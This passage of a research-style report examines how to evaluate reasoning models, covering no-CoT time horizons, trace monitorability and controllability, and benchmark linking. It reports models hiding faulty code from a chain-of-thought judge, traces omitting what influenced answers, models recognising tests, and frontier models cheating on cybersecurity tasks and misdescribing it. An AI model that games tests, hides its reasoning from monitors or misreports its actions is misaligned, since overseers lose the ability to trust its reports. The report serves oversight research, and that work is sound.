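The analysis also estimates Astra's time horizon, the measure METR uses, for work without a reasoning trace. The usual method fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to show where the curve should drop. On the main group of 31 sets, the best-fit estimate was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

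The analysts therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They consider 15 to 40 minutes most likely, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. Astra would plausibly fail such long tasks, but the estimate depends on how many of them the analysts invent. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

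Without the sets that gave near-perfect or very uncertain results, Astra's median horizon on the remaining 16 is only 2 to 3 minutes, no longer than GPT-5.5's overall figure. However, the excluded sets contain many of the tasks on which Astra improved most. The accuracy figures are good evidence that Astra can do more without a reasoning trace, but the size of the gain in minutes remains uncertain.

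According to the same analysis, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, made its own estimate of 30 minutes using only mathematics. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, that AISI's results suggest the horizon may have grown about tenfold. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), AISI's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

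### Meaningless text that helps

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that rows of dots did not improve their model's accuracy, but filler text does help at least one newer model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that putting the numbers from 1 to 500 after a question, while still requiring an immediate answer, raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 14.6).

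The numbers contained no information about the problem, so the gain probably came from extra computation, as in Pfau and colleagues' experiment with dots. The effect varied by task. The same list raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 3.7 points, but shorter lists lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on one set of numerical strategy questions. The mathematics result is still direct evidence that a recent model can do useful work without writing readable steps.

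### Why models write less

OpenAI's researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra to find out why their reasoning has become less visible. According to the Russian business publication Инк, they attributed the change to the models' architecture, training methods and growing ability, and to efforts to reduce computation.

Developers have a financial reason to accept shorter traces. OpenAI found earlier that a fairly small model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is then easier to check but needs more computing, which becomes expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

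In ordinary use, Astra also produces empty or nearly empty traces more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester has to decide how to score these. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, leaves the trace empty for 30 of them and averages 3.8 out of 4 for coverage on the rest. Leaving out the empty traces gives an average of 3.8, which describes only the traces that exist. Scoring them as 0 lowers the average to 2.66, which reflects how much reasoning a reader can expect to find.

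OpenAI measured the effect of these changes with a judge model that reads a trace and answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the judge has to say whether a hint changed the answer. In others, it has to identify the steps used or predict some property of the result. *Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A judge that detects 90% of the cases where a hint mattered and clears 80% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores 0.

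At most trace lengths, the judge scored lower on Astra's traces than on GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap was especially large when both models used the medium reasoning setting, because Astra wrote much less. It narrowed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, which suggests that much of the gap comes from how little Astra writes. However, a tester using the model at its normal settings will see the larger gap.

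In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers. Even Astra's longer traces often gave a reason that seemed independent of that opinion. Hint tests showed the same kind of omission in older models.

But Astra's final answers to these health questions cited the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In Young's keyword search, GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, mentioning clues in its traces but not in its answers. Checking only the trace or only the answer can therefore underestimate how much a model discloses.

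Judges generally did better with the reasoning trace than without it, but a trace can also make their verdicts less accurate. For example, OpenAI's judge flagged honest programming solutions as suspicious because their traces included shortcuts that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried and dropped.

### Traces shaped on instruction

To measure controllability, researchers give a model an ordinary question and an instruction about its trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of traces that comply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 such tasks, and reported results for 13 models.

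The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that the paper's scores for following instructions about reasoning ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI says that no "current frontier model" scored above 15.4%, but that phrase probably excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because the test also included newer Claude models. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final output 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

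Astra is much better at this. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reports these scores:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A longer trace has more chances to break the rule, so it matters to compare traces of similar length. Astra's 60.9% can't be compared directly with the range from the earlier paper, which also includes traces of other lengths.

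A trace that complies with instructions may reveal little about how the model reached its answer. In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still gave the correct answer. A judge would give this trace full marks for legibility and none for coverage. The model probably recalled the answer from memory, so it didn't need to work it out in writing.

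Models may have less freedom over what they write in their reasoning on harder problems. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so when a problem requires written reasoning, some of the necessary work should still be readable.

OpenAI has not found the cause of Astra's higher score. In an earlier experiment with an open model, OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. Astra's controllability instead rose during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to answer without a trace. The two may have risen together because a model that needs its trace less is freer to write whatever the prompt asks for, or because they have a common cause.

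OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability. The study reported by Инк counts architecture among the reasons that reasoning has become less visible. These claims don't necessarily conflict, because a model can write less without being better at following instructions about what it writes.

Controllability scores are also an imperfect proxy because they measure whether a model can follow an open request to change its trace, not whether it would disguise its reasoning for its own purposes. OpenAI warns that its tasks cover only a few ways of changing a trace and may overestimate or underestimate controllability. In some tests in the later study, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection. The Astra result is therefore a reason to rely less on how a trace looks, but it doesn't show that Astra's ordinary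 traces are dishonest.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers and ignored the reasoning steps that led to them. Training that also rewarded good steps could only reward those a grader recognises as good.

If training rewards a model when a grader approves its reasoning traces, the model can raise its approval rate by correcting its mistakes or by making them harder to notice. Suppose it writes 60 sound traces and 40 flawed ones, and the grader approves 57 of the sound traces and 8 of the flawed ones. If the model only makes its mistakes harder to notice, the grader might approve 57 sound traces and 36 flawed ones. The approval rate would rise from 65% to 93%, while the share of sound traces would stay at 60%.

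Anwar and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by training a small programming model to pass the tests it could see while keeping a judge from noticing anything wrong in its trace. Hidden tests checked whether its programs worked. After training, the model passed the visible tests with faulty programs 86.3% of the time. The judge flagged 1.4% of these cases and 2.9% of the others, so a clean trace was no evidence of a working program.

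The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that grading individual reasoning steps might improve safety but may require training the model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning less useful for oversight. The Forum leaves open which consideration should take priority.

OpenAI says it avoids directly rewarding reasoning traces in its leading models, but it has accidentally rewarded them. Its investigation found that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused the reviewer. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on its traces, so avoiding such rewards does not by itself keep controllability low.

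### Training for informative traces

Training can also make traces more useful. Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for helping to predict the output that follows it, without asking a judge whether the trace looks good. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and the reward for each pair is

reward = [log p(output | own trace) − log average p(output | each trace)] / length of output

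Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of three others. The average is 0.3, so the expression in brackets is log 3, or about 1.10. If the output is equally likely after all four traces, the reward is 0, because its own trace contains no information specific to it.

The method caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on the weaker ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, because the model could otherwise make its traces predictive by giving words private meanings.

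In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues started from the version of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to reason briefly, and measured how much of the lost legibility and coverage the new training restored:

| Questions | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 23.6% | 72.5% |

According to the abstract, the method recovers "most or all" of the loss, but it recovers more than half only on GPQA. The model had also trained on GPQA questions, so the other two rows are better evidence of how well the improvement carries over to new subjects. Controllability showed no meaningful change on GPQA after the researchers accounted for trace length.

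The programming model improved more. The share of its attempts that produced a faulty program that passed the visible tests fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of these programs that the judge caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. As a result, the number that escaped the judge fell from about 85 to 17 per 100 attempts. Most of that reduction came from the model writing fewer such programs, since the number would have fallen to about 26 even if the judge had still caught only 1.4% of them.

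These results show that a developer can repair some of the damage without training on a judge's opinion, but they don't establish that the repaired traces are faithful. A trace that only states the final answer also makes the output easy to predict, so it can earn the reward without explaining anything. However, coverage scores rose on the question sets, which suggests that the traces there regained some of their missing steps.

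### Recognising a test

Astra's traces also contain more remarks about being tested. When OpenAI reran 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation, Astra's traces showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo used six artificial situations designed to elicit deception or sabotage, which may be easier to recognise as tests than ordinary coding tasks.

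When a model recognises that it is being tested, the results of some tests are distorted more than others. It still has to solve a mathematics problem to score well on it. In a hint test, however, a model might mention the clue only because it has identified the prompt as a possible test, and the result would then overstate how often it does so in normal use. OpenAI compares tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded to contaminated tests. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

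Testers can leave out the runs in which a trace mentions the test and see whether the result holds. OpenAI did this for its simulated coding tasks and found that the difference in serious misbehaviour between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed nearly the same. But this check can't remove runs in which the model recognised the test but didn't write that it had.

A falling rate of visible test recognition could therefore be misleading. Suppose one model recognises 50% of tests and mentions it in 80% of those cases, so its measured rate is 40%. If a later model recognises 80% of tests but mentions it in only 30% of those cases, its measured rate is 24%, although it recognises more tests. So far, the visible signs of recognition have increased. An OpenAI report quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of them than GPT-6 Astra.

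### Cheating that the trace leaves out

AISI studied whether models cheat on cybersecurity tasks in which they have to find a hidden piece of text. The rules set out what the models may do. All five models broke them in some runs, although nobody had prompted them to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
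|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 18%. The small differences among the three GPT models could easily be due to chance. The true rates may also be higher, because the language model AISI used to find violations may have missed some.

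Neither reading the traces nor asking the models about the cheating reliably detected it. The models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time, and even when they acknowledged a forbidden action, they often presented it as permitted. AISI says that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive, so a model may have misjudged the rules rather than hidden what it did. In either case, the trace could omit that the model did not solve the task in the way the test was meant to measure, which is the fact that matters most to a tester.

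## How can the kinds of evidence be combined in one assessment?

A tester who wants to combine these kinds of evidence should first decide what she wants to claim about the model. Different claims need different evidence:

| Claim about the model | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It answers these questions correctly | Final answers, with the prompt and settings |
| It solves new problems of this kind | Final answers to variants or newly written questions |
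| It can fail in a particular way | A confirmed failure, which doesn't show how often users will meet it |
| It reasons correctly | Traces or proofs whose steps a grader has checked |
| It explains its answers truthfully | Hint tests, or changes to the trace that should alter the answer |
| It is better than a model that took a different test | Questions or models that the two tests share |

### Levels of evidence for reasoning

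Nwadike and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for claims about reasoning. Level 0 consists of final answers only. Even then, they want testers to publish the prompt format, sampling settings, token limit and any tools, so that others can compare the scores. Level 1 adds the traces, but nobody has checked them, so a tester can describe their length but not claim that the reasoning is correct. At Level 2, software or a judge has checked every step, and the tester can report two scores:

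step validity rate = average share of a trace's steps that pass the check

verified solution rate = share of traces in which every step passes

Suppose a model writes ten traces of ten steps each, with one false step in every trace. Its step validity rate is 90% and its verified solution rate is 0%. If instead nine traces are flawless and the tenth is wrong throughout, both rates are 90%.

The verified solution rate is closer to what people mean by sound reasoning, but it penalises long traces, just as multiplying a process reward model's step scores does. It also drops when a model tries a wrong approach and then corrects it. The tester therefore has to decide whether to grade the whole trace or only the argument the model finally relied on.

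Nwadike and colleagues treat faithfulness as an addition to Level 2, not as a higher level. They deliberately change important steps and measure faithfulness as the share of these changes that alter the answer as expected.

They also suggest measuring accuracy at several token limits and averaging the results, to see whether a model adapts the length of its work to the problem. If accuracy is 40% at 500 tokens, 60% at 1,000, and 80% at both 2,000 and 4,000, the average is 65%. But a model that had memorised every answer would do equally well at every limit and get the highest average, so the accuracy at each limit is more informative than the average.

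None of the three levels requires variants, so a model could reach Level 2 by reciting worked solutions from its training data. To address this, Nwadike and colleagues separately recommend that reasoning benchmarks include a program that generates new questions.

### A profile of several scores

RQEval, the framework by Şenol and colleagues, instead gives each model six scores. Besides final-answer accuracy, robustness to rewording and the check for contradictions between neighbouring steps, it measures:

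- whether the model gives the same answer in three runs
- whether its traces are similar across those runs
- whether it reaches correct answers with few tokens

In Nwadike and colleagues' terms, RQEval provides detailed Level 0 evidence but only weak evidence about the reasoning. Four of its six scores depend on the final answers, and none of the six measures faithfulness. A one-sentence response automatically gets full marks on the contradiction check. Of the seven models, Phi-2 had the best result on this check (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (0.426).

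Şenol and colleagues also combine the scores into a weighted average, with different weights for different uses. In their example for legal work, the contradiction check has a weight of 0.35 and accuracy has a weight of 0.15. A 3-point gain on the contradiction check could therefore offset a 7-point loss of accuracy, a trade-off few lawyers would accept. A user who needs a minimum level of accuracy should set that minimum first and then compare the models that meet it.

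The choice of weights made little difference to the rankings. Six of the seven sets of weights put the models in the same order, partly because the scores based on final answers rise and fall together. An earlier version of the analysis had produced many more changes in rank. Şenol and colleagues then found that their software could count a "5" inside "25" as a correct answer, and that it treated two differently worded versions of the same answer as inconsistent. Correcting these faults removed most of the changes in rank.

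### A worked assessment of 200 problems

Suppose a tester takes 200 problems from an existing benchmark and writes three variants of each. The model answers 180 of the originals correctly, and for 160 of those it also answers all three variants correctly. An LLM judge then reads the model's traces for those 160 original problems. After correcting for the judge's known error rates, the tester estimates that 144 of the traces are sound.

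| Result | Share of the 200 | 95% confidence interval | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 correct answers | 90% | 85% to 93% | The model gives the right answer to questions like these |
| 160 also correct in every variant | 80% | 74% to 85% | Its success on these problems survives the changes tested |
| 144 of these with a sound trace | 72% | 65% to 79% | It also writes a correct argument for the original problem |

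The intervals treat the 200 problems as a random sample of a larger set, and the last one also assumes the judge's error rates are exactly right. If the judge accepts 90% of sound traces rather than 95%, the 72% rises to 77%.

The 90% is final-answer accuracy. Some of the correct answers may come from memory, since the benchmark already existed.

The 80% is better evidence that the model can solve new problems, but the model had not necessarily memorised the 20 problems it lost. A model that solves each variant 96% of the time, with independent errors, will get all three right 88% of the time. That is almost exactly the 160 out of 180 in this example, so occasional slips could explain the whole loss. With ten variants per problem, the same model would get them all right only 66% of the time. The 80% is therefore comparable only with results based on the same number and kind of variants. The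 tester should also publish the percentage of individual variants the model solves, which doesn't fall just because she adds more of them.

The judge read the traces for 160 correct answers and found 144 of them sound, which is 72% of all 200 original problems. It did not read the traces for the other 20 correct answers, and some or all of these may be sound. The share of original problems with both a correct answer and a sound trace is therefore between 72% and 82%, before allowing for sampling error. The 144 sound traces are also 90% of the 160 that the judge read, so a headline of "90% sound" would be true but easy to confuse with the 90% accuracy.

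None of these figures measures faithfulness. If the model worked out every answer before writing its justification, it could still get 90%, 80% and 72%, because the assessment doesn't test whether the answers depended on the traces or whether the traces give the real reasons.

To find out, the tester could add a hint test. Suppose that planted clues change the model's answer in 40 cases, and that the model mentions the clue in its trace in 26 of them. The tester has to report this faithfulness result of 65% separately, because it is a share of the 40 changed answers, not of the 200 problems. Multiplying it by 72% would not give the share of problems on which the model reasons both soundly and truthfully.

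### Comparing models that took different tests

When the questions change from test to test, testers lose the common scale that fixed questions provide. As *GIM* (2026) points out, a score of 0.7 on easy questions does not represent the same ability as 0.7 on hard ones.

Anchor questions, which appear in both tests, can restore the scale. The calculation uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, use the simplest version, the Rasch model, which has one parameter for each question. If θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty, then

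probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it. Rearranging the formula gives the ability from an observed share of correct answers, p:

θ = β + ln[p / (1 − p)]

Take the model with 90% accuracy in the example and call it A. For simplicity, treat its 200 problems as equally difficult and set that difficulty to 0. Its ability is then ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20. A year later, model B takes a test with 50 of the old problems as anchors and 150 new ones. It gets 96% of the anchors and 80% of the new problems right:

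ability of B = ln(0.96 / 0.04) = 3.18

difficulty of the new problems = 3.18 − ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.79

expected score of A on the new problems = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.20 − 1.79)) = 60%

B's 80% looks worse than A's 90%, but B seems to be the stronger model because its problems were harder.

This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because B answered only 50 anchors. The 95% interval for its score of 96% runs from about 87% to 99%. Across that interval, A's expected score on the new problems could be from 29% to 85%, and at the upper end A would be the better model. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) includes this kind of uncertainty in the final scores by linking the tests repeatedly, using many plausible values of the question parameters.

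Anchors can also mislead. They have to come from an older test, so later models are more likely to have seen them in training. If B remembers some of them, the calculation will overestimate both B's ability and the difficulty of the new problems. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of statistical methods for finding questions that behave differently for different groups, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide such differences in some questions and create false ones in others. One remedy is to start with a provisional set of anchors, remove those that behave inconsistently, and repeat until the set is stable. Adding more anchors makes the link more precise only if they are sound.

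*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that tests can also share test-takers instead of questions. This suits language models because a stored model doesn't remember an earlier test as a person would. In the example, we could estimate A's score to within about 8 points by running it on the 150 new problems, without any formula. However, companies withdraw models, and this method requires the old model to remain available.

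Wang and colleagues use a fixed panel of nine models for this purpose, in tests of refusals, instruction following and resistance to pressure from the user. Each model attempts each question 40 times, which lets the researchers calculate the question's difficulty. If the existing questions are too easy or too hard for a new model, a program searches for questions that the model passes about half the time. The panel then answers these new questions too, which places them on the same scale as the existing ones.

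Questions that a model has about a 50% chance of passing are the most useful, because the information a question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 at 50% and 0.0475 at 95%, so a tester needs about five times as many questions at 95% to estimate the model's ability equally well. But it is hard to estimate the difficulty of questions suited to a model much stronger than those in the panel. If a question is 4 units above the ability of the panel's best model, that model has a 1.8% chance of passing each attempt and a 48% chance of failing all 40. If it fails them all, the tester learns that the question is very hard, but not how hard. Testers therefore need to add stronger models to the panel from time to time.

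### Indices that link many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

The slope shows how quickly scores rise with capability. For example, OpenAI's o1 has an estimated capability of 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.28 and a slope of 3, the expected scores would be 50% for o1 and 75% for GPT-5.

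The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula can place two models on the same scale even if they share no benchmarks, as long as scores from other models link the benchmarks they took. This lets researchers track progress over a longer period than a single benchmark covers before it saturates.

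Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses each model's best score on each benchmark across different settings. Someone who runs a model at its cheapest setting may therefore get weaker performance than the index suggests.

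A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. For narrower comparisons, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes recalculating a model's capability from benchmarks in one field, such as mathematics.

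Contamination and wrong answer keys in the linked benchmarks still affect the index through the scores that go into it. Ho and colleagues also think their estimates of the newest benchmarks' difficulty are too high, because few models have done well on them yet. The index can support a claim that one model is generally more capable than another, but it contains no evidence that either reasons soundly.

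Even two versions of the same test can be hard to link. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's time horizon estimates for seven models that had taken both version 1.0 and version 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the line relating the new estimates to the old had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. If one model's time horizon was twice another's in version 1.0, the line predicts that it would be about 2.3 times as long in version 1.1. Adding a constant to the old logarithmic values would therefore miss part of the change.

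Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 to 31 shared models, if they vary as much as the ones in his data. He recommends choosing, in advance, shared models or questions that cover the full range of scores. His paper is a preprint by a single author, but the wide interval from seven models supports his point.

### Reproducibility and cost

Changing the questions also makes it harder for others to repeat a test. If a program generates the questions, the tester can keep its seed (the number that determines which questions it produces) private until the test is over, then publish it so that others can generate the same questions. In an adaptive test, where each model gets different questions, the tester also needs to publish which questions each model received and how difficult she judged them.

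Extra evidence costs money because the model has to write more responses and someone has to grade them. RQEval needs six responses per question, three to the original and one to each of three rewordings, which comes to about 41,000 responses for 975 questions and seven models. The panel method of Wang and colleagues needs 360 responses per question before a new model is tested. Adaptive testing can offset some of this expense later by asking each model fewer questions. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hofmann and colleagues (2025) that used results from 102 models to calibrate MMLU questions and could then test a model with a fiftieth of the usual number.

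Using an LLM judge does not always save expert time. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check a trace, checking all 160 traces in the worked example would take 40 hours. Labelling the roughly 200 sound traces needed to check the judge would take 50 hours, and the experts would also have to label flawed ones. For a single assessment of this size, the experts might as well grade the traces themselves. A judge saves work when testers use it on thousands of traces, although they still need a smaller check for each new model.

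### What testers should disclose

Readers can match results to claims only if testers publish enough detail. For the assessment of 200 problems, this would include:

- the number of problems behind each percentage, with a confidence interval, and whether several problems came from one template
- the model version, prompt, token limit, tools and number of attempts
- how the tester made the variants, who checked that their answers were correct and unambiguous, and how many she rejected
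- which traces the judge read, the judge's version and full prompt, and whether it had the answer key
- the judge's error rates on traces from this model, and how many expert labels they come from
- the anchors or shared models behind any comparison with another test
- whether the judge read the full trace or a summary

*Application*, the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on adversarial testing, recommends that confidence intervals account for the judge's errors as well as the choice of questions. It also recommends reporting the judge's agreement with people separately for each model.

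A summary of a trace can leave out a false step, or give a clear reason where the full trace was confused. If the judge in the example had read summaries, the 72% would apply only to the summaries, and the tester would not know how many of the full traces were sound.
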